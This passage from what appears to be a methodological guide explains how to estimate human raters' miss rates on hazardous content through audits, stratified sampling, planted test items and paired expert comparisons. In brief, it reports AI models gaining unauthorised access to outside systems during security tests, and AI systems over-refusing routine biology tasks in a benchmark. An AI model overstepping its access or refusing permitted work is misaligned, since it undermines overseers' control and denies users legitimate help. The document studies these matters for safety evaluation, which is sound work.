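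The Act's reporting duty covers automated systems, not human raters. But the method of Wei and colleagues needs only a set of flagged items and a set of passed items, so it works the same way whether people or software sorted them. Wei and colleagues use "false negative rate" to mean the share of violations among passed items, while most statisticians use it to mean the miss rate.

They aim to estimate that share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% probability. For the keyword filter, where 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic, this would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. The standard formula for the number of randomly chosen passed items is

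*n* ≈ (1.96 ÷ *r*)² × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*,

where *p* is the share of hazards among the passed items and *r* is the acceptable relative error, such as 0.2 for 20%.

| Hazards among passed items | Labels needed for ±50% | Labels needed for ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (the keyword filter) | 360 | 2,250 |
| 0.4% (the example audit) | 3,800 | 23,900 |
| 0.1% | 15,400 | 95,900 |

When hazards are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many hazards the experts find, not how many items they read. They need to find about 15 hazards for an error of ±50% and about 96 for ±20%. In the example audit, meeting the ±20% target would narrow the estimated miss rate to between 35% and 44%, but at five minutes an item it would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of work for one expert.

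The formula also requires a value for *p*, which the audit is meant to estimate. A developer can take a rough value from a small pilot or an earlier audit. Guessing low is safer, because a guess that is too high makes the sample too small.

### Splitting the passed items by risk

Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling to reduce the number of expert labels needed. A screening model scores every item the raters passed, the auditor groups the items by score, and experts label a random sample from each group. If the model is reasonably good, most of the missed hazards are in the high-scoring groups, where experts can find many of them with few labels. The scores only guide the sampling, and experts still judge whether each sampled item is hazardous, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

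In the running example, say the model gives high scores to 4,000 of the 99,000 passed items.

| | Items | Experts relabel | Experts find hazardous | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-scoring** | 4,000 | 400 | 36 (9%) | 360 |
| **Low-scoring** | 95,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

For a group of *N* items, of which experts relabel *n* and find *x* hazardous, the estimated number of misses is *N* × *x* ÷ *n*. Adding up the groups gives the total, *M*. With *C* hazards caught, the miss rate is

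*M* ÷ (*M* + *C*) = 360 ÷ (360 + 600) = 37.5%.

Despite the zero in the table, the 94,400 low-scoring items that experts didn't check may include hazards. By the rule of three, if experts find no hazards in *n* random items, the true share is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The rule holds because the chance of drawing *n* clean items in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true share, and this falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Here *n* is 600 and the limit is 0.5%, so the low-scoring group could contain up to about 475 hazards. Adding them to the 360 would raise the miss rate to 58%.

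The usual formula for the standard error does not account for this possibility. It adds up *N*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* across the groups, using the observed shares for *p*, and takes the square root. A group with no observed hazards adds nothing to the sum, as if it were certain to contain none. The resulting interval, 29% to 44%, is far too narrow.

A more cautious method is to calculate exact limits for each group and split the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Allowing 2.5% for the lower limit and 1.25% for each group's upper limit gives an interval of 255 to about 1,200 misses. The table compares this with simple random samples. All three intervals treat the number of hazards caught as exactly 600.

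| Sample of passed items | Expert labels | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 hazards found | 500 | 40% | 7% to 70% |
| Random, 4 hazards found | 1,000 | 40% | 15% to 63% |
| Stratified, 36 hazards found | 1,000 | 37.5% | 30% to 67% |

For the same 1,000 labels, stratifying doubles the lower limit but slightly raises the upper one, because the method is cautious. The developer can now be fairly sure that the generalists miss at least three hazards in ten, which may be enough to justify retraining them or sending technical items elsewhere. A developer who wants to show that the miss rate is low needs a lower upper limit, which requires experts to read more low-scoring items. To limit the unseen hazards in a group of *N* items to *B*, experts need to label about 3*N* ÷ *B* items and find no hazards. Lowering the limit on unseen hazards from 475 to 100 would therefore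 require them to read 2,850 low-scoring items and find no hazards.

The most efficient way to divide labels among groups is in proportion to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the group's size and *p* is the share of its items that are hazardous. This favours groups that are large or mixed. If the low-scoring group really contained 36 hazards, for a total of 396, the best split of 1,000 labels would be about 380 for the high-scoring group and 620 for the low-scoring one. The low-scoring group gets more labels because it is so large, even though almost everything in it is safe.

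Because *p* isn't known for each group beforehand, Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each group and using the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary hazard and one imaginary safe item to every pilot, so that a group whose pilot contains no hazards still receives labels. They also recommend groups of equal size. In their simulation on the toxic comments, the best designs saved up to half the labels that random sampling needed, while the worst saved none. Using more groups didn't help when toxic comments were rarer, because each group then had too few pilot labels.

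Savings on technical content could be smaller. Wei and colleagues had 100,000 labelled comments for training their screening model, and few developers will have nearly as many expert labels in biology. Toxicity also depends largely on wording. A screening model that relies on wording may miss neutrally written hazards, as generalists do, and experts would then have to find them among the 95,000 low-scoring items.

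The estimate is still unbiased in that case, but this only means that it would be right on average over many audits, and a developer usually carries out just one. If the low-scoring group contained 190 hazards, 30% of audits with 600 labels would find none of them, and the developer would then probably underestimate the miss rate. If an audit found one, that one hazard would add 158 to the estimated number of misses.

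### Anthropic's review of contractor conversations

Anthropic's 2026 review shows how hard it is to check passed items at a very large scale. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

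Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | A random 30 |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Anthropic can read flagged transcripts to learn how many of the flags pointed to real misuse, but someone would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate how many hazardous conversations the model passed. Constantin mentions no such sample, and neither does thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the *Risk Report* (2026) in which Anthropic disclosed the gap. Anthropic may still have taken one, so it remains unclear whether the check covered only flagged transcripts.

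Anthropic would have learned little from a simple random sample in any case. If experts had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the total, or about 133,000 exchanges, could still have been hazardous. Lowering that upper bound to 100 would require experts to label about 4 million exchanges and find none hazardous, so random sampling is impractical for measuring very rare misuse in a very large archive.

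Stratified sampling would have been more informative. Anthropic could have drawn most of its sample from transcripts that the model scored just below the threshold, and from the contractors, the vast majority, who could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. It would still have needed some labels from the rest.

As Constantin describes it, the model screened the human turns, meaning what the contractors wrote. If a contractor asked a bland question and received a hazardous answer, the screen covered only the question. An expert sample should include the answers, because otherwise the experts would also miss hazards that appear only there.

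### The audit of the helpful-and-harmless dataset

An older audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), did relabel items that raters had preferred as harmless. The items came from Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains conversations with an AI model that crowdworkers compared for use in training. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, without guidelines on what counted as harm. They then picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the "chosen" response. The audit relabelled a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen conversations.

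They had first read 400 conversations to define three categories. In the random sample, they judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, with explicit answers to the provocation or hostile opinions about minorities.

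With about 4,200 labels, the margin of error on the 43.7% is only about 1.5 percentage points, so sampling error is not a concern. The figure's denominator is the chosen conversations rather than all harmful ones, so it isn't a miss rate. It isn't quite a false omission rate either, because the crowdworkers never declared these responses safe. They only picked the less harmful of two options, so when both were harmful, a crowdworker who correctly identified the worse one still left a harmful response as the chosen one. The mistake comes later, if a developer treats the chosen response as harmless.

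The relabelling also did not assess technical hazards. The annotators were the paper's authors, AI researchers from McGill University and the Mila institute in Canada, and each conversation got one label. They accepted the crowdworkers' idea of harm and checked whether the model had refused to engage, which an attentive reader can judge without specialist training. Their categories did not address whether a chemical procedure would work. A detailed but useless recipe would therefore have counted as harmful, while a responsible-sounding explanation that included a dangerous detail could have counted as acceptable.

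Technical hazards may also have been scarce in the data. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the crowdworkers' provocations into ten topics, including racist language, theft, pranks, violence and drugs. None of the ten was for biology, chemistry or computer security, so specialists in those fields might have found few items to judge.

The audit was still useful because it revealed a defect that agreement statistics would not have. Chehbouni and colleagues also trained small models on the data to look for consequences. A version of GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. They attribute the difference to the many chosen responses in which the responding model had simply failed to understand.

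### Where audits go wrong

Each hazard found among the passed items represents many others, so small flaws in an audit can change the result a great deal. In the basic audit, one item that an expert wrongly calls hazardous adds 198 to the estimated number of misses.

Removing the column of generalists' labels may not be enough to hide them from the experts, because an expert who receives a batch of 500 passed items can guess that they all passed. The auditor should therefore shuffle the flagged and passed samples into one queue. This also makes hazards less rare, which may help the experts stay alert. In the basic audit, 17% of the 700 shuffled items are hazardous, compared with 0.4% of the passed items alone.

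Policies change between the original labelling and the audit. If one of the two hazards in the 500 passed items was acceptable under the rules the generalists had at the time, counting it as a miss gives a miss rate of 40%, and leaving it out gives 25%. Experts have to apply the old policy to measure the generalists' performance, and the new one to find out what is wrong with the dataset today. They can record both labels in one reading if the developer has kept the old policy and the date of each label.

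Archives often lack attachments or earlier messages that the generalists saw, which can hide a hazard from the experts. Archives can also contain more than the generalists saw. If a generalist saw only the first half of a conversation and the expert reads all of it, the expert may recognise a danger that the generalist could not have seen. That is still a miss for the pipeline, and the developer may want to count it, but the remedy is to show raters more of the conversation rather than to train them better.

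Experts will be unable to judge some items, and dropping those items can badly distort the result. If the experts in the basic audit left 10 of the 500 passed items undecided, those 10 would represent 1,980 items in the dataset. If all of them were hazardous, the miss rate would be 80%. The auditor should send undecided items to another specialist. If any remain undecided, the auditor should report the miss rate with those items counted as hazardous and again with them counted as non-hazardous.

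Items from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so 500 messages from 50 conversations provide less information than 500 messages from 500 conversations. The formulas above assume independent items, so they would give too narrow an interval for messages clustered in this way. Drawing one message from each sampled conversation avoids this, as long as the weights account for conversation length. Otherwise, messages from short conversations count for too much.

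An audit also can't find misses in files that were left out of the pool. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. These were records of model behaviour rather than rater labels, but a label audit can overlook files in the same way if a labelling vendor keeps some projects in a separate system.

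Anthropic then widened the pool to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

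## Planting items of known hazard

When Anthropic widened its search, the four incidents it already knew about served as a test of whether the search worked. A developer can test human raters in the same way. Specialists prepare hazardous items and harmless look-alikes, and the developer adds them to the normal queue without telling raters which items were planted. The share of planted hazards that raters fail to flag is their miss rate on those items.

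The main advantage of planting items over an audit is that nobody has to search for the hazards. If one item in 10,000 is hazardous, experts have to read about 600,000 randomly chosen items to find 60 hazards. At five minutes each, that takes 50,000 hours. Even if specialists spent three hours writing and checking each planted item, 60 hazards and 60 look-alikes would take 360 hours.

The disadvantage of planting is that it tests raters only on hazards specialists thought of, whereas an audit samples the hazards actually in the queue. If users have found a kind of dangerous request that no specialist imagined, raters could miss every instance of it and still score well on the planted items.

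The harmless look-alikes help detect indiscriminate flagging. A rater who flags every text that mentions a pathogen may have a very low miss rate without understanding any of the texts, and only false alarms on the look-alikes reveal this.

### Sixty planted hazards

Suppose specialists plant 60 hazards, half of them obvious and half disguised in neutral technical language, and raters miss 21.

| Planted hazards | Number | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
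|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 3 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| Disguised | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| All | 60 | 21 | 35% | 24% to 48% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples and is usually a little narrower than the exact method.

The 35% depends on the specialists' decision to write equal numbers of each kind. If real hazards are 10% obvious and 90% disguised, the expected miss rate is

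0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 55%.

This is above the top of the 24% to 48% interval, which accounts for chance variation but not for an unrepresentative mix of items. In medicine, this problem is called spectrum bias. A diagnostic test that easily distinguishes patients with advanced disease from healthy volunteers may do much worse on the early and ambiguous cases that doctors see in practice.

In general, the overall miss rate is the sum of *w* × *m* across the kinds of hazard, where *w* is each kind's share of real hazards and *m* is its miss rate. The standard error is the square root of the sum of *w*² × *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of planted items of that kind. In the example, the 95% interval around 55% runs from 39% to 71%. Planting 54 disguised hazards and 6 obvious ones would have narrowed it to between 43% and 67%, because more of the items would have been of the kind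 that makes up most of the real hazards.

The developer seldom knows the real mix. The hazards that raters have already flagged are a tempting guide, but they include too many obvious ones. In the basic audit described earlier, generalists caught an estimated 600 hazards. Suppose specialists sort these into 120 obvious and 480 disguised, which makes 80% disguised. Dividing each number by the catch rate for planted items of that kind corrects the mix:

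| Kind | Caught | Catch rate | Estimated total | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 120 | 90% | 133 | 13 |
| Disguised | 480 | 40% | 1,200 | 720 |
| All | 600 | 45% | 1,333 | 733 |

The corrected mix is 90% disguised, and raters missed about 733 hazards. A developer who applied the unadjusted 35% miss rate to the 600 caught hazards would have estimated only 323 misses. The correction is rough, since the interval for the disguised catch rate alone allows from about 830 to 1,950 disguised hazards. The correction also cannot account for a kind of hazard that raters never catch, because no flagged item would reveal that it exists.

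Having more raters label the same 60 items improves the estimated miss rate less than the number of labels suggests. If 20 raters each label all 60, the developer has 1,200 labels, and a formula that treats them as independent would give a margin of error of under 3 percentage points. But the labels cover only 60 hazards. If every rater misses the same 21, the 19 raters after the first add no information about how raters would handle a new hazard.

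### Hazards and their look-alikes

*BioSecBench-Refusal*, the biology benchmark with 46 concealed hazards, is a good model for building such a set. Wintermute and colleagues paired the hazardous tasks with 61 routine ones written by the same team of specialists. Each routine task comes from published research, but many contain dangerous-sounding words. In one, a user wants to design peptides that bind to a snake toxin, a task similar to antivenom research. The hazardous tasks avoid obvious warning words and hide the danger in attached data.

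The routine tasks were essential for interpreting the results. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them. These refused between 1% and 62% of the hazardous tasks, so even the strictest missed 38%. They also refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and the two refusal rates were strongly correlated (0.91). The strictest systems were mostly refusing more of everything, but the hazardous tasks alone would have made them seem the best at recognising danger. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which seem to have reacted to wording.

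The benchmark has no human baseline. Specialists wrote the tasks and reviewed them internally, but Wintermute and colleagues report no test of how many hazards a biologist or a generalist would spot, so the AI results can't substitute for a human miss rate. A human test would need to give raters suitable tools, because a generalist who can't open a protein file would miss the hazard regardless of what they know.

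In one version of the benchmark, the AI had to decide whether to accept each task and name the risk. A refusal of a hazardous task counted as correct only if at least one named risk matched one named by a human reviewer. This method would work well for human raters too, because asking them for a reason would distinguish hazards they recognised from those they flagged by luck.

The look-alikes need expert labels too. Wintermute and colleagues don't regard their routine tasks as perfectly safe, and use them to measure how strict a system is. Some of these tasks could belong in a restricted severity tier under a cautious labelling policy, and flagging them would then be correct.

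*RefusalBench* (2026), another test of AI models on biology, matches prompts more closely. It groups them in threes that share the same task framing and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class. If raters treat the versions differently, length or style is unlikely to be the reason. Marshall and colleagues cite a similar design in FORTRESS, a benchmark that matches adversarial prompts with benign counterparts in several fields, including chemical and biological weapons. With human raters, each version should go to a different person, since anyone who sees two nearly identical texts may guess that one is a test.

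### When raters recognise the test

Raters may treat a seeded item differently if they can tell that someone planted it, which doesn't require understanding the content. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) studied crowdworkers who compared pairs of videos. Some pairs were "gold" items with known answers, used to screen out careless workers. In the original gold items, the better video also had the larger file.

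The researchers invited 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies and gave them four versions of the gold items. Fifteen passed the original version, a version with the two videos swapped and a version with random file names, but all 15 failed the version in which the worse-looking video had the larger file. They had apparently been reading the file data instead of judging the picture. Because the researchers chose workers they already suspected, the 15 in 26 rate can't be used to estimate how common this practice is among crowdworkers in general.

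The trick distorted the results of a later test. Workers used a scale from −3 ("much worse") to +3 ("much better") to compare original videos with versions compressed so lightly that the difference should have been invisible, so the average score should have been near 0. It was −1.60 with no gold items, −1.92 when the original gold items were used to screen workers, and −0.09 with the redesigned items. A badly designed check can therefore make results less accurate by passing workers who have learned to exploit it.

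Raters can recognize planted text by its length, an unusual item number, a missing conversation history or the prose style of the specialist who wrote it. The developer can test for this before starting by asking people who haven't seen the set to pick out the planted items from a mixed batch. If they do better than chance, the set needs revising.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether golden questions resemble real work. They recruited 90 people to choose the safer of two AI responses in nine cases, two of which were golden questions. The golden questions looked like the other cases for half the annotators and included an instruction to pick a particular response for the other half. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining seven cases.

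| Type of golden question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like real work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each group and seven cases per person, this difference could be due to chance. All the annotators also knew that their bonus depended on an attention check.

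Liu and colleagues also recommend golden questions with highly certain answers, which they select by taking the questions on which a reward model is most confident. This is sensible for catching inattentive annotators, and their questions concerned topics such as cyberbullying and smuggling, which most adults can judge. For technical hazards, it would select the wrong items, because a model trained on generalists' choices tends to be most confident where generalists agree. The planted set would therefore consist largely of items they find easy. In the example above, this would give a miss rate near 10% when the real one is 55%. Specialists have to establish the answers, and the set should include hazards that generalists are likely to get wrong.

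Tying pay to the results creates another difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, a bonus for passing a threshold gives annotators a reason to reduce their effort until they only just pass. Adding golden questions then makes the outcome more predictable, but slowly, at a rate of roughly 1 ÷ √(*n* log *n*) for *n* questions. If annotators' effort were fixed, predictability would improve exponentially.

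### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long planted test items in routine baggage screening. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that security officers at a European airport caught 88% of the planted threats and missed 12%. Earlier studies had found catch rates of about 80% and 90%.

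The planted images were not always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of them. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags.

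Unconvincing images could make the officers' catch rate look better than it is. At the extreme, if officers caught every unrealistic image, their miss rate on the 66% that looked realistic would be 18% instead of 12%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in other tests. Tests use different threats and conditions, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone, but it shows that a single catch rate means little without a description of the planted items.

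Airport officers also have an advantage over generalist raters because they are trained to recognise the objects they look for. The closest parallel to a technical hazard in text is probably a security flaw in code, and people with relevant training miss those too. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change containing a planted flaw in how the program checked its input. They were much more likely to find the flaw when the code made a familiar kind of attack visible.

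Participants who had missed the flaw could then look again, knowing there was something to find. Some found it, but many still did not. A second look helps explain why a rater missed a hazard. A rater who finds it after a warning was probably inattentive or not suspicious enough, while one who still can't find it probably lacks the knowledge. The same step would work for generalist raters, as long as the developer scores only the first answer and gives the warning after the main measurement.

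### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In the 2005 experiment that drew wide attention to this effect, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

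In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 planted cases, half of which had cancer, in a single laboratory session.

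| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in normal work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed the patients were real.

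Rarity also seems to matter separately for each kind of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players looking for 78 kinds of illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater could similarly catch a common hazard but miss a rare one.

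Psychologists mostly explain the effect as a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates this threshold, *t*, from *d*′, which measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else. In its simplest version,

miss rate = Φ(*t* − *d*′) and false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rater in the first section, with a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 1%, has a *d*′ of 2.58 and a threshold of 2.33. If the same rater lowers the threshold to 1.5, the miss rate falls to 14% and the false alarm rate rises to 6.7%, although the rater has learned nothing.

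Planting many hazards gets results quickly but can make raters look better than they are. Raters who see a batch in which half the items are hazardous learn to expect hazards and may flag anything slightly suspicious. The developer could then measure a miss rate of 14% for people who miss 40% in ordinary work. The harmless look-alikes give some protection, because a jump in false alarms shows that raters have lowered their threshold for flagging.

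To avoid the problem, the developer can plant hazards slowly.

| Planted hazards as a share of the queue | Items raters must label to include 60 planted hazards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 120 |
| 10% | 600 |
| 1% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 60,000 |

When real hazards are very rare, even a low planting rate makes hazards much more common in the queue. If one real item in 10,000 is hazardous, planting at 0.1% makes hazards 11 times as common. Planting is most useful for very rare hazards, but it also changes their frequency the most.

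### How well the effect carries over to text

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that no target was present (a very large standardised effect of −1.80). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

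The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Without this feedback, it can reverse in some tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted images or other stimuli into categories without feedback, and applied a category more broadly as it became rarer. Labelling text is arguably closer to sorting than to finding a weapon in a suitcase, and generalist raters seldom learn whether a label was correct. Rarity could therefore raise or lower their miss rate, and by how much is uncertain.

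Some of the misses in laboratory studies may also happen because people press the wrong button. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct an answer can reduce misses. Raters who spend several minutes on a text are probably less likely to make this mistake, but the developer should still let them change a label.

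A developer can test whether the planting rate affects how often its own raters miss hazardous items by planting the same items at two rates, such as 1% and 20%, and assigning raters to a rate at random. If the miss rates are similar, the higher planting rate is probably safe to use for that task. If raters miss fewer items but raise more false alarms at the higher rate, the miss rate measured at the lower rate is closer to their everyday performance.

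Planting can also change raters' performance over time. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen. When the researchers added trials with a known target and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the rare targets in the remaining trials.

Detection improved only for the kinds of target that the researchers had planted. In one experiment, 160 students searched for both a T and an O. Their detection of each letter improved more when it appeared in more of the extra trials, and did not improve when it never appeared in them. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often.

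If text raters behave similarly, a long-running programme will make them better at spotting only the kinds of hazard it plants. The measured miss rate would then fall faster than the real one. Specialists can detect this by holding back some kinds of hazard, introducing them later and comparing the miss rate on their first appearance with the rate on the familiar kinds. Withholding feedback until the measurement ends may also help, although Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback itself.

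### Preparing and handling planted items

Dangerous text makes a realistic test but is risky to produce and circulate. The usual solution is to remove or change the details that would make it work. For model answers, this can undermine the measurement. If the policy defines a hazard as text that would really help an attacker, an answer with a broken critical step is no longer hazardous, and a rater may be right to pass it.

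Planting requests avoids much of the difficulty, because a request can show a dangerous purpose without containing the information it asks for. The resulting miss rate applies only to requests, though, and raters may do worse on long technical answers. To test raters on answers, a developer can use a policy that counts text as hazardous if it appears to give dangerous instructions, whether or not they work. A specialist who didn't write the item should then confirm that it is still hazardous under that policy and that the remaining text would not help anyone cause harm.

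Access to the planted items should be as limited as the test allows. Restricting access, as Wintermute and colleagues do, protects against misuse and keeps the tasks from becoming familiar. Raters have to see the items they label, but they don't need to download them, and no rater needs to see the whole set. The developer should keep the list of planted items separate from the labelling system and retire items that have leaked or been in use for a long time.

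Planted items must also stay out of the developer's products and procedures. If raters pass 21 planted hazards and nobody removes them, those 21 enter the training data marked as safe. A flagged item can also set off an investigation of a user who doesn't exist. Evans and colleagues, who planted mammograms from fictitious patients, blocked them from any official interpretation. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on one, they revealed that it was a test.

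The radiologists had all given written consent, and a hospital ethics board had approved the study. The radiologists knew that planted cases might appear but not when, so the researchers could be open about the study without spoiling it. Developers can also tell raters in advance that planted items may appear, and explain who will see the results and what they are for.

Results from planted items should seldom count against individual raters. Under European rules, airport security officers whose catch rate on planted images is too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. But those officers have trained for that task, while a generalist who misses a disguised biological hazard lacks knowledge that the job never required. Individual scores are also very noisy. If 100 raters each have a true miss rate of 40% and each sees ten planted hazards, about five of them will miss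 seven or more by chance, and about five will miss one or none.

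## Having generalists and specialists label the same items

To find out how much of generalists' miss rate comes from a lack of knowledge, a developer can have generalists and specialists label the same items and compare their labels one by one, which statisticians call a paired design. The generalists' miss rate alone doesn't show this, because specialists would also miss some hazards when they get tired, hurry or misread the policy. If generalists miss 40% of hazards and specialists would miss 35%, hiring specialists would cost a great deal and reduce misses only slightly.

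### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both groups need the same items, instructions, time limit and tools. If specialists have ten minutes per item and generalists have two, the comparison partly measures the effect of time. Each rater should see the items in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones, and no rater should see another's labels. Each item also needs the same number of raters from each group. Comparing the vote of three generalists with the label of a single specialist mixes the effect of knowledge with the effect of voting.

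Giving both groups the same tools can still favour specialists, who may recognise a compound at sight that a generalist would have to look up. The developer can test how much this matters by giving web search to a random half of the generalists. If those with search miss far fewer hazards than those without, search may be all the generalists need. If they miss about as many, they probably don't know what to look for.

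The specialist raters can't also supply the reference labels, because they would show no misses if scored against their own labels. A separate expert panel has to set the reference, preferably with more time than the raters get and with adjudication of disputed items. Its members should come from different institutions than the specialist raters, since people who trained together may overlook the same hazardous content, and the specialists' measured miss rate would then be too low.

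As in an audit, the hazards must not come only from items that generalists have already flagged. They can come from a random sample that includes items generalists passed, or from a set written by specialists. As with planted items, the miss rates apply to that particular mix of hazards.

### An example with 80 hazards

Suppose the panel has identified 80 hazards, and one generalist and one specialist label each of them.

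| | Specialist caught it | Specialist missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generalist caught it** | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| **Generalist missed it** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Generalists missed 30 of the 80 hazards (37.5%), and specialists missed 10 (12.5%). Specialist knowledge probably made the difference for the 24 hazards that only specialists caught. The 6 that both missed suggest another cause, such as a very long text, an unclear policy or a subfield that the specialist didn't know. If the developer kept both readers and flagged an item whenever either objected, only those 6 (7.5%) would get through.

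If the specialists' own labels were the reference instead of a separate panel's, the same table would show 70 hazards instead of 80. Specialists would appear to miss none of them, and generalists would appear to miss 24, or 34%. The 4 hazards that only generalists caught would wrongly count as false alarms, and nobody would know about the 6 that both groups missed.

To check that the difference is not just luck, statisticians use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which the two groups disagreed. There are 28 of these, split 24 to 4. If expertise made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 4, in either direction, would then occur about once in 5,600 tries. With larger counts, a common shortcut is to calculate

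(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*),

where *b* and *c* are the two kinds of disagreement, and to treat anything above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. Here it is 14.3.

The test ignores the items on which the groups agreed, but the size of the gap depends on them. A split of 24 to 4 among 800 hazards would be just as significant, although the miss rates would differ by only 2.5 percentage points. The developer therefore also needs an interval for the difference. With *n* hazards, its standard error is

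√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n*,

which is 6 points in the example. The gap is 25 points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 37.

The main benefit of having both groups label the same items is that neither group can get an easier set. It improves precision only modestly here. With two separate sets of 80 hazards, the margin of error would have been about 13 points instead of 12.

Smaller differences take many more items to detect. If the groups disagree on 35% of hazards, as in the example, an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point gap requires about 42 hazards, and the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap requires about 270.

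The set also needs harmless look-alikes, because specialists could miss fewer hazards simply by flagging more items. Suppose generalists flag 20% of the look-alikes. If specialists flag 10%, they are much better at telling hazards from harmless text, scoring 2.4 on the *d*′ scale from signal detection theory while generalists score 1.2. If specialists flag 45%, their *d*′ is only 1.3, and most of their advantage comes from flagging more readily, which generalists could match by lowering their own threshold.

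### Whether more generalists would help

Generalists are cheaper than specialists, so a developer might prefer to have three generalists read each item. The group's miss rate depends on the voting rule, each rater's miss rate, and whether the raters miss the same hazards.

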